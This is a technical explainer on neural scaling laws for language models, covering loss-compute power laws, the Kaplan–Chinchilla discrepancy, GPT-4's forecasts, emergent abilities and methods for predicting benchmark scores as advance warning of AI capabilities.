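# Scaling laws as advance warning of AI capabilities, and whether other kinds of AI have them

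## What is a scaling law, and how well does it predict a language model's loss?

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates an AI system's performance to its size, the amount of data used to train it and the amount of computation used in training. The best-known scaling laws concern large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers train a series of small models, measure the error of each, draw a curve through the results and extend it to predict the error of a larger model they have not built yet. Developers use these curves to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. People concerned about the risks of AI are also interested in them, because a developer who can forecast a model's performance before training it might be able to warn the rest of the world. How much warning is possible depends partly on what the curves measure and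 how far they hold beyond the data they were fitted to.

### Loss, compute and the power law

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. During training, a program feeds it real text and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the model, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

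Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. To compute it, researchers run the model on text it has not seen, take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token, and average the results. A loss of 2 means that the geometric mean of those probabilities is e^(−2), or about 14%. A model that had learned nothing and gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8.

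Compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. A common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each parameter and each token, making the prediction takes about two operations, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

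The simplest scaling law ties loss to compute:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C. E is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, A·C^(−a), is the reducible loss. The constant A sets its overall height, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. The reducible loss follows a power law, meaning that it varies as a fixed power of compute.

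Suppose the floor is 1.7, a model's loss is 2.7, and the exponent is 0.05. The reducible loss is then 1.0. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which brings the total loss to 2.59. Ten thousand times the original compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.2), or about 0.63, which brings the total to 2.33. Halving the reducible loss would take about a million times the original compute.

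That is a small improvement for the added compute, but a very regular one. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms turns the formula into log(L − E) = log A − a·log C, a straight line with slope −a. Forecasting a large model's loss then means extending that line. Theorists have several explanations for why the line should be straight, discussed later. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats the law as a local empirical model and not a universal theorem, because different experimental conditions give different slopes.

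### Where the laws came from, and why two of them disagreed

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) traces the formula to a 1994 paper by Corinna Cortes and colleagues on how a neural network's error falls with more training data. The first broad measurements came from the Chinese company Baidu, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017). The researchers took large datasets for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, split each into subsets that were each about twice the size of the last, and looked for the best model for each subset. In all four fields, error fell as a power of the amount of data. The exponents were mostly between 0.07 and 0.35 in size, while existing theory had predicted 0.5 or 1. Better model designs reduced the error but didn't change the exponent.

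Hestness and colleagues also described three regions of a learning curve. With very little data, a model does hardly better than guessing. With more data, its loss falls as a power law, then levels off near a minimum that more data can't lower. A forecaster who has measurements only from the first region can't use them to extrapolate the power law.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), most of them at OpenAI, extended scaling laws to compute. They trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, over eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A model's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference. They didn't fit a floor to the loss because none of their models seemed close to one, but they noted that the trend had to level off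 eventually. They also estimated where their laws would contradict each other. Their results implied that efficient training needs only slowly growing amounts of data, so at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, the loss predicted from compute would fall below the lowest loss possible with that much data. They said their estimate of this point could be off by about a factor of ten in either direction.

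Kaplan and colleagues also studied how a developer should divide extra compute between a larger model and more training text. They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, so most of any increase should go into size. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and found that it grows as about C^0.50 (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). With ten thousand times the compute, a developer using the older exponent would train a model about 830 times larger on only 12 times as much text, while one using the newer exponent would increase both a hundredfold.

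The newer figure comes partly from a fuller version of the law:

L(N, D) = E + A₁/N^α + A₂/D^β

One term shrinks as the model grows and the other shrinks as the data grow. For a fixed compute budget C = 6ND, the model size N that gives the lowest loss is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, the exponent is about one half. This method gave 0.46, and two others that Hoffmann and colleagues tried gave 0.50 and 0.49. To test the result, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

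So who had made the mistake, and where? Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule, the plan by which the size of each adjustment shrinks over the course of training. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this with over 900 training runs. They first reproduced the older result and then changed one thing after another. On one of their two datasets the exponent for model size moved like this:

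| Setup | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Training and counting in the 2020 manner | 0.84 |
| Counting the computation in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| No decay, but learning rate, batch size and an optimizer setting tuned for each model size | 0.50 |

The starting point is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had corrected a raw figure of 0.88 for the effect of batch size, the amount of text used for each adjustment to the model. Learning-rate decay, the suspected cause, explains very little of the discrepancy. The rest comes from how compute was counted and how training was tuned, and both affect the results for small models most. Leaving out the last layer understates compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. The 2020 setup also used the same length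 of warmup, an opening phase in which the adjustments start tiny and grow, for every model, so the small ones had to train for longer than was optimal to get through it.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion by assuming the 2022 formula was true and simulating models of the sizes in the 2020 study. Like that study, they left the parameters that convert tokens into numbers out of the count. The simulated exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78. With parameters counted this way, the true relation at small sizes is not a power law, and a straight line approximates only part of it. They also addressed a second mismatch, in the exponent for loss against compute, which was 0.057 in the older work and 0.178 in the newer. This difference again comes partly from the parameter counting and the small scale. It also arises because the older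 formula has no floor, so its exponent describes the whole loss, while the newer exponent describes only the part above the floor, E.

The misleading fit looked very good, which is worrying for forecasters. When Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result, their straight line had an R² of 0.999, where 1 would be perfect. A reader could not have told from the plot that the small models were handicapped. The episode also shows that a scaling law describes a particular training recipe. A forecaster in 2021 who assumed the recipe of the time would have underestimated how good a model could be trained with Gopher's compute budget, and underestimating is the worse error for early warning.

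The 2022 result has held up better. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found errors in the original fit of the formula above, and when they corrected them, the third method agreed with the other two. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and confirmed its main guidance.

### Forecasting GPT-4

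These studies mostly fitted curves to finished models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an attempt to predict a flagship model's loss during its development. The team trained smaller models by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law with a floor to their losses. They measured loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. The team made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started and used none of its partial results. According to the report, the curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy", though the report gives no percentage.

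OpenAI tried the same with a measure closer to an ability, the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, each with tests that a correct program must pass. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed. OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the pass rate over a group of problems and found that the negative of this average falls approximately as a power of compute, much as loss does. Taking the logarithm helps because it shows improvements that barely change an ordinary score, such as going from one success in a thousand tries to one in a hundred.

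The team based this forecast on models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and registered it before GPT-4's training ended. They set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows results for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. According to the report, predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, with the main exception being the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

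The result is impressive, but the method works only if the small models have a pass rate above zero, so OpenAI limited it to problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once given enough attempts. OpenAI therefore predicted how fast performance would improve on tasks that small models could already do, though rarely. The method can't forecast performance on tasks that small models never get right. An outsider couldn't have made this forecast, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute.

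### How far small experiments reach in 2026

Developers still plan their work around this kind of extrapolation. For example, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a "scaling-focused framework" for decisions about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For years, the published evidence on how well such extrapolation works was incomplete. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many omit details needed to reproduce their results.

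The cleanest public test so far comes from Marin, a project that develops language models in the open. Marin publicly forecast the final loss of the largest model in its Delphi series before training it. That model has 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ operations to train. The forecast was based on 300 times less compute and came within 0.2% of the actual loss, according to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's page for a smaller model in the series. All the models followed the same fixed recipe.

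An error of 0.2% is very good, though a little larger than it sounds, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. By Epoch AI's fit to the Chinchilla data, a well-balanced model trained with 10²³ operations has a loss of about 2.03, of which only about 0.21 is reducible. At that scale, a 0.2% change in loss corresponds to a roughly 10% change in compute.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that very small models can yield an accurate scaling law if researchers search thoroughly for good training settings, such as the learning rate. Many researchers had concluded that models below about 100 million parameters were useless for this purpose. The paper fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one of 268 million. With 4 combinations of settings per model size there was no visible law, with 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256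 it was accurate. Larger models are much less sensitive to these settings. The share of combinations that came close to the best possible loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Such a thorough search is practical with small models because a single run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million.

Their forecasts held over about one order of magnitude. Forecasts further out are less reliable because the floor, E, dominates the loss of a very large model, and small models' losses are too far above E to provide much information about its value. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with fresh samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data and diverged beyond it. The same problem arose when they compared two designs for the transformer, the standard architecture of language models. From the same measurements, the fit predicted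 that the second design would eventually overtake the first if each could have its own floor, but that the first would stay ahead if both shared one.

Uncertainty in the exponent causes a similar problem. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that the effect of this uncertainty on the forecast grows with the logarithm of the distance from the pilot runs. An error of 0.01 in the exponent shifts the forecast reducible loss by about 2% one order of magnitude beyond those runs and by about 10% four orders beyond them.

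Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much predictions can differ between curves that fit the same data about equally well. They took four published series of models, including Delphi and Meta's Llama 3, and fitted the five-constant formula in N and D by the standard procedure. Then they searched for other values of the constants that matched the data at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each series. The highest and lowest curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Only part of this difference comes from poor optimization. The standard fits missed the best achievable match by 2% to 180%, but in an artificial example, two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of almost 75.

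Marin's forecast could succeed over the same distance because the true curve can lie inside a wide band of plausible ones, and a good choice of method can produce a forecast close to it. One accurate forecast does not show that the next will be as close, and anyone who publishes a single line without the band around it overstates what the data support.

These forecasts assume that the large model differs from the small ones only in scale, but often other things change too. A developer may run short of good text and start to repeat it or mix in worse text. The ordinary formula has no term for repetition or data quality. *InfoLaw* (2026) adds both, and its forecasts for new mixtures and for models of up to 7 billion parameters were off by 0.15% on average and 0.96% at worst. So a forecast can still be accurate when the data changes, provided that the forecaster knows about the change and has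 measured its effects. The training recipe may also change, or behave differently at larger scale. When Marin scaled up an existing recipe to 32 billion parameters, the run at first went broadly as expected but had many more loss spikes (sudden jumps in the error) than before.

And the line itself may bend. Hoffmann and colleagues already saw slight curvature at the high end of their data. Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula for such cases, which with a single bend is

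L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)·(1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c·f)

The bend lies at compute d. On logarithmic axes, the slope is −a before the bend and −(a + c) after it. The constant f sets how gradual the change is, and each additional bend adds another factor of the same kind. Unlike a plain power law, this form can describe performance that gets worse before it gets better. Compared with four simpler formulas, it extrapolated best on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks.

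However, the formula cannot predict a bend from measurements taken far below it. When C is well below d, the expression in the large brackets is almost exactly 1, so the constants that describe the bend have too small an effect to measure. For a sharp bend, with f = 0.1, the extra term is one ten-billionth when C is a tenth of d. Caballero and colleagues generally fitted their curves to data that already included points near the bend.

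### From compute to a date

Suppose that none of this goes wrong, and a developer knows what loss any given budget will buy. Preparing for a new ability still takes a longer chain of forecasts:

future compute → loss → abilities → date

To forecast when AI will gain a capability, someone has to estimate how much compute developers will have and when, which depends on chips, electricity and investors' money. They then have to predict the loss that compute will achieve, work out what a model with that loss will be able to do, and attach a date to the result. A scaling law supplies only the step from compute to loss.

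An error there also changes the predicted date. If the compute behind the largest models grew fourfold every year, the ambiguity that Mlodozeniec and Frei found, a factor of 14 to 146, would shift the date when models reach a given loss by roughly two to three and a half years. Better training recipes also shift that date, always to an earlier one.

Predicting abilities from loss is even less reliable. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* points out that even where a trend extrapolates well, it is not clear how it translates into different behaviour. Kaplan and colleagues made much the same point in 2020 by comparing loss to economic growth. An economy's smooth growth does not show which technologies produce it, and a smoothly falling loss may likewise hide changes in what a model can do.

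## Does a predicted loss tell observers which abilities will appear?

Loss is an average over many kinds of text, but people who want advance warning usually care about a specific ability, such as whether the next model will be able to write malicious software. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed out that the average can fall smoothly while a specific ability appears abruptly. One of their examples was three-digit addition in GPT-3, a series of OpenAI models that differed mainly in size. Every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%.

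A language model's average loss can be predictable even when its performance on a particular task is not, because any one task is a tiny part of what the model predicts. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to a sum. If the loss on those tokens fell from 5 to 0, the average loss would fall by 0.000005, far too little to notice on a scaling curve. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than any particular day.

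In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores stay near chance until compute reaches some threshold, then climb well above chance. They listed dozens of examples, but warned that the threshold for a given ability is not fixed. GPT-3 started to do simple arithmetic at about 2 × 10²² operations, while Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³.

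Another of their examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM, which has the same basic design, later scored above chance with about eight times the compute of the largest GPT-3. A flat line can therefore mislead even experts into thinking a new kind of model is needed when scaling up the existing design would be enough.

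### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. The same outputs from the same models can show a sudden jump on one metric and a gradual rise on another. Researchers who give credit only for completely correct answers miss any progress a model makes before it can produce them.

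If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. For a 100-token answer, the probability is p¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a perfect 10-token answer | Chance of a perfect 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | under 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
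| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |

From the first row to the last, single-token accuracy rises by about a quarter, while the score on ten-token answers rises more than eightfold. The score on 100-token answers stays close to zero until single-token accuracy is nearly perfect.

The GPT-3 results for addition are at least consistent with this explanation. If the loss on the answer's tokens falls as a power of compute, C, then so does the negative logarithm of the score, Q:

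−log Q = A/C^α

By this measure, the 13-billion-parameter model is at 2.53 and the 175-billion-parameter model, which took about 13 times the compute, is at 0.22. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.9. Extending the line to a 6-billion-parameter model gives a score of about 0.6%, which agrees with the reported "less than 1%". Two points and an upper limit can't establish a law, but they show that a sudden jump on an ordinary plot can be a straight line on another.

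A forecaster might miss an ability that is still weak. On a test of 100 sums, a model with a success rate of 0.6% would more likely than not get none right, and its score would look like a true zero. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that some abilities seem absent from small models only because the test has too few questions to detect them.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. For six of their emergent tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answer and found that it fell even among small models whose scores were flat. They still thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model picks a category rather than writing a long answer that could be partly right. The falling loss also did not let them predict the scale at which the score would start to rise.

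### What the scoring argument leaves standing

People who use a model usually need the whole answer to be right, since one wrong token can stop a program from running and one wrong digit makes a sum wrong. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) replied to the 2023 paper that in many practical and policy settings, the metric that matters may be discontinuous. In that case, a smoother metric helps a forecaster only if it predicts the one that matters.

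A predicted loss doesn't always show which abilities will appear. One of the smoother metrics in the 2023 paper was token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed to turn the model's output into the correct answer. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) tested this metric on a task where models recover a word from its scrambled letters. Edit distance improved steadily with scale at first, then leveled off, and it was only weakly related to the share of words the models got exactly right.

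On multiple-choice tests, some jumps in performance remain even under continuous metrics, which can register slight progress. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and on C-Eval, a similar benchmark. Besides accuracy, they used two continuous metrics: the probability that the model gave to the right option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities for all the options. All three metrics began to improve only once the model's loss had dropped below a certain level. Snell and colleagues also found that emergence remained on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, when they used a continuous metric.

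*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, adds arithmetic and translation tasks to the list of jumps that remain. It also criticizes how the 2023 paper counted emergent abilities. If four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, their results would fall below that paper's threshold for an emergent ability, though most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

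Chance may also decide whether a particular model gains an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed, which sets details such as the starting values of the parameters. The researchers trained the models to add and tested them on numbers of unfamiliar lengths. The results fell into separate clusters instead of spreading around an average, even when the metric was continuous (the largest loss on any single token of the answer). An average over many seeds could therefore rise smoothly as more runs succeed, even though each run either learns the skill or fails to. The task was artificial, and it's unclear how often large language models behave like this. But a developer usually trains a flagship model only once, so a smooth average would be of limited help in predicting whether that model will have the ability.

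The scoring argument is therefore right that a model can be changing internally while its score stays flat. That matters for warning, but the argument doesn't provide a way to predict when the score will rise.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

A multiple-choice answer is a single choice, so the ten-token example does not explain why scores on these tests are so irregular. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation from loss to score for five families of models on twelve benchmarks. It has four stages:

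1. Take the log-likelihood of the right answer, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it out of everything it could write next.
2. Turn this back into a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the options on offer, which gives the right answer's share.
4. Give the model a point if the right answer has the largest share, and no point otherwise.

For each question, they calculated the correlation between compute and the result of each stage across the models in a family, where 1 means perfect agreement. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. The second stage did not change correlations based on rank order, since a higher log-likelihood always means a higher probability. After the third stage, only 40% were above 0.75, and the fourth stage lowered the correlations further. The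 other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

Prediction becomes harder at the third stage because the result also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model picks the right answer. If it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option, it picks that option instead.

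More compute can even turn a right answer into a wrong one while the loss improves. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 and a tempting wrong answer 0.005, and a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The larger model has a better log-likelihood on this question but ranks the wrong answer first. Such a reversal is plausible because Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options both tend to rise as compute increases. Presumably a better model learns what sort of answer fits the question before it learns which one is correct.

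These effects don't cancel out over a long test. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score changes only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer, so there is no reason for gains and losses to balance. The Brier score, which the 2023 paper used as a smoother alternative to accuracy, doesn't solve the problem because it also depends on the wrong options. Forecasting scores on multiple-choice tests would therefore require predicting the probability of each wrong option on each question, and these probabilities can vary by many orders of magnitude for the same probability of the right answer.

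### Predicting a score in two steps

One practical response is to forecast the quantity that scales predictably and then convert it into a score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, to predict the scores of two much larger models: one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters trained on about 5 trillion. Training the ladder took about 1% of the compute used to train the two larger models.

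The first step predicts the task loss: the negative log-likelihood of the right answer, divided by its length in bytes. For this they used the same formula in model size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues had used for ordinary loss. The second step converts task loss, L, into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

Acc(L) = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Each task has its own fitted constants a, b, k and L₀. The curve is flat and close to chance at high loss, and it levels off near a perfect score at low loss.

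The forecasts for both targets were within 2 percentage points on four of the eight tasks, including MMLU, and the average error over all eight was about 4 points. Predicting accuracy from size and data in a single step gave an average error of over 30 points. The two-step method did worst on two sets of science questions, where it overestimated the large models' task loss and so underestimated their scores.

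Errors tended to be larger on tasks where a small model's task loss fluctuated more between its last few checkpoints (a correlation of 0.82), so these fluctuations gave some warning of which forecasts would fail. Bhagia and colleagues had left out two tasks for being too noisy, so the average error is a little lower than it would have been with those tasks included.

The format of the questions mattered too. Bhagia and colleagues had the models rate the text of each possible answer. In the more familiar format, the model sees all the options and picks a letter, but models can't do this until they have several billion parameters. So the same questions can give a usable trend in one format and a flat line in the other.

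Loss is also useful for predicting abilities because models with the same loss often have about the same abilities, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. Lourie and colleagues, in their 2026 review of small-scale experiments, call this "perplexity-capability correspondence" (perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss). The correspondence is much weaker when models differ in more than scale, so an observer can't always infer a new model's abilities from its loss and the records of earlier models.

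### Failed laws and successful ones

The most discouraging evidence comes from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which re-examined how scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study changed as loss fell. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores were noisy, had no trend, got worse with scale, changed direction or rose suddenly.

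They also found that apparently minor choices could change the trend. On CoQA, a set of questions about conversations and passages, models trained on one body of web text seemed to do better at a given loss than models trained on another. When the researchers measured loss on computer code instead of web text, the order reversed. They then compared two studies that shared ten tasks and found that performance followed different trends on three of them. Performance on CommonsenseQA went up and down in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which gave the models more answer choices.

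A month later, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reported much better results. The Apple researchers trained 130 models of up to 17 billion parameters and found that a single formula, −log Q = A/C^α, described accuracy on twelve benchmarks well. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero. The same formula fits the GPT-3 addition scores and is close to the one OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's pass rate on programming problems.

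They fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to predict models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2 points, ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 points on GSM8K (school-level mathematics problems). The two-step method's error on their data was about three times as large. It often fitted the known models more closely but predicted the new ones less accurately, because any error in the predicted task loss carries over into the second step.

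Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, used a neural network instead of a formula to forecast models' test scores. They trained it on 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. For a new run, the network takes the model's test scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest of training. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 points. The standard S-shaped formula had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it each model's true future loss.

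They also built two other versions of the network. One was given only the average probability the model assigned to the correct tokens, a stand-in for average loss, and the other was given only past scores. The version with only past scores did better than the one with average probability on eight of the ten standard benchmarks they list. Average loss added little to what a model's past scores already showed, but the probabilities of individual tokens did help.

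Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also measured more than average loss. They gave models solutions written by an expert (a person or a stronger model) and recorded how well each model predicted each token. From these records they calculated 80 metrics, such as how often the expert's next token was among the model's top five predictions, with extra weight on rare tokens or on places where the model was uncertain. They combined the metrics to rank 18 models from six families on difficult reasoning tests. On held-out tests, this ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on general text.

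Researchers used similar metrics within single training runs to predict scores at up to 18 times the compute, with about half the error of existing methods. They could also rank 25 sets of training data with roughly 10,000 times less compute than testing models directly would take. However, such a ranking only shows which datasets will produce better models, not how good those models will be.

### Why all of these results can be true

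Most of the disagreement comes from what the researchers held fixed. Krajewski and colleagues used one architecture, one mixture of data and, for their main law, one ratio of tokens to parameters. When they switched to a dataset of general web text, scores on mathematics and code fell to chance, while scores on eight other tasks still followed the formula with new constants. Their law seems to hold for each recipe separately. Lourie and colleagues compared different datasets and experimental set-ups, where irregular results are much more likely. Hu and colleagues likewise found that the error of the standard formulas was about four times as high on new families of models as on a repeat of a familiar run with a new seed.

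The studies also differ in how much signal they require. Krajewski and colleagues left out any run that scored within 5 points of chance, and they acknowledge that their forecasts become reliable only above an amount of compute that varies by task. Lourie and colleagues kept tasks with sudden improvements and counted them as failures. They call a task predictable only if its scores form a straight line after a simple transformation, so a clean S-shaped curve doesn't qualify. Other methods might predict some of their 28 irregular tasks, but they won't help with tasks that are mostly noise or that get worse with scale.

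The studies also forecast over different distances. Krajewski and colleagues had an average error of 2 points at up to 6.7 times the compute. Bhagia and colleagues had an error of 4 points, but their targets used roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest model in their ladder. It isn't obvious that the direct formula would still be more accurate at that distance. Hu and colleagues forecast at most the last four fifths of a run, so their longest forecast covers a fivefold increase in compute. Because their method needs the first fifth of the run, any warning comes after training has begun.

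Averages are also easier to predict than single tasks. If 100 abilities each appeared all at once, at points spread evenly over several orders of magnitude of compute, the average score would rise in a nearly straight line. A forecaster could use that line to predict correctly that the next model will have 60 of the abilities instead of 50, but not which ten will be new. The average may be enough for an investor, but someone worried about one dangerous ability needs to know whether it is among the ten.

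### When every small model scores zero

Nearly all of these methods rely on small models that already show some sign of the ability. If the small models all score zero, a curve that shoots up at the next scale fits the data as well as one that never rises. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), for example, fitted an ordinary S-shaped curve to the two smallest models in the Qwen2.5 family, which scored close to zero on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The curve predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would solve almost all the problems, but the model solved 12%.

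Finer measurement helps if the true success rate is low but above zero. Researchers can detect a success rate of one in 10,000 if they run the model enough times, but the number of attempts needed grows as the rate falls. Measuring the probability that the model gives to a correct solution takes less compute, and that probability is never exactly zero. However, it may have little to do with the score. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of academic questions, by their loss on correct solutions. The result agreed with the true ranking no better than chance.

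Snell and colleagues tried to bring the ability forward instead. Fine-tuning a model means training it further on examples of a particular task. They found that fine-tuned models begin to improve on a task at a higher loss, and hence at a smaller scale, than models that only see a few examples in their prompt. More fine-tuning data moves this point further. They described performance as flat until the loss, L, falls below a threshold, E, and as a rising straight line after that:

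Performance = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

They then measured how E changes with the number of fine-tuning examples, D, and fitted the formula E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C, where C is a constant, not compute. Extending this curve down to the handful of examples in a prompt forecasts where the ability will emerge without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks where the answer was already known, fitting it to models that were still close to chance. It worked for models with 4.3 times as much compute on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only 2.3 and 1.9 times on the other two. If the compute behind the largest models grows fourfold a year, these factors amount to about six months to a year of warning. Snell and colleagues note that they fall far short of the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 on problems that small models could sometimes solve.

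Even these figures may be generous, because Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true threshold in loss. According to Epoch AI's fit to the Chinchilla data, which describes different models and text, a model trained with 10²² operations would need about eight times the compute to lower its loss by 0.1. The permitted error could therefore be larger than the lead, although many actual errors were much smaller than 0.1. Snell and colleagues also made one real prediction, for a hard programming benchmark called APPS. Meta's Llama 2 models solved less than 0.2% of its problems, and they predicted that the ability would emerge at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this prediction because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

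The hints in *Hinted Scaling Laws* reach much further. van Adrichem and colleagues made each problem easier by an adjustable amount, for example by showing the model the first part of a worked solution. Small models that fail without help then succeed some of the time, and their scores rise smoothly as the hints get stronger. Stronger hints have much the same effect as more compute, so one formula can describe both:

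Q ≈ σ(β₁·C + β₂·H + β₃)

Here C is the logarithm of compute, H is the strength of the hint, the βs are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The full version also allows for a floor and a ceiling. Researchers fit the formula to small models' scores at many hint levels, then set H to zero to forecast a large model's score without hints.

A forecast that used hints, based on Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, came within 3 points of the GSM8K score of the model trained with 10²³, which was 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The Delphi forecast used an especially strong kind of hint, in which a second model that has read the solution influences the choice of each token. It also required several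 copies of the small models with different seeds. With a single seed at each level of compute, the average error was about 10 points instead of 3.

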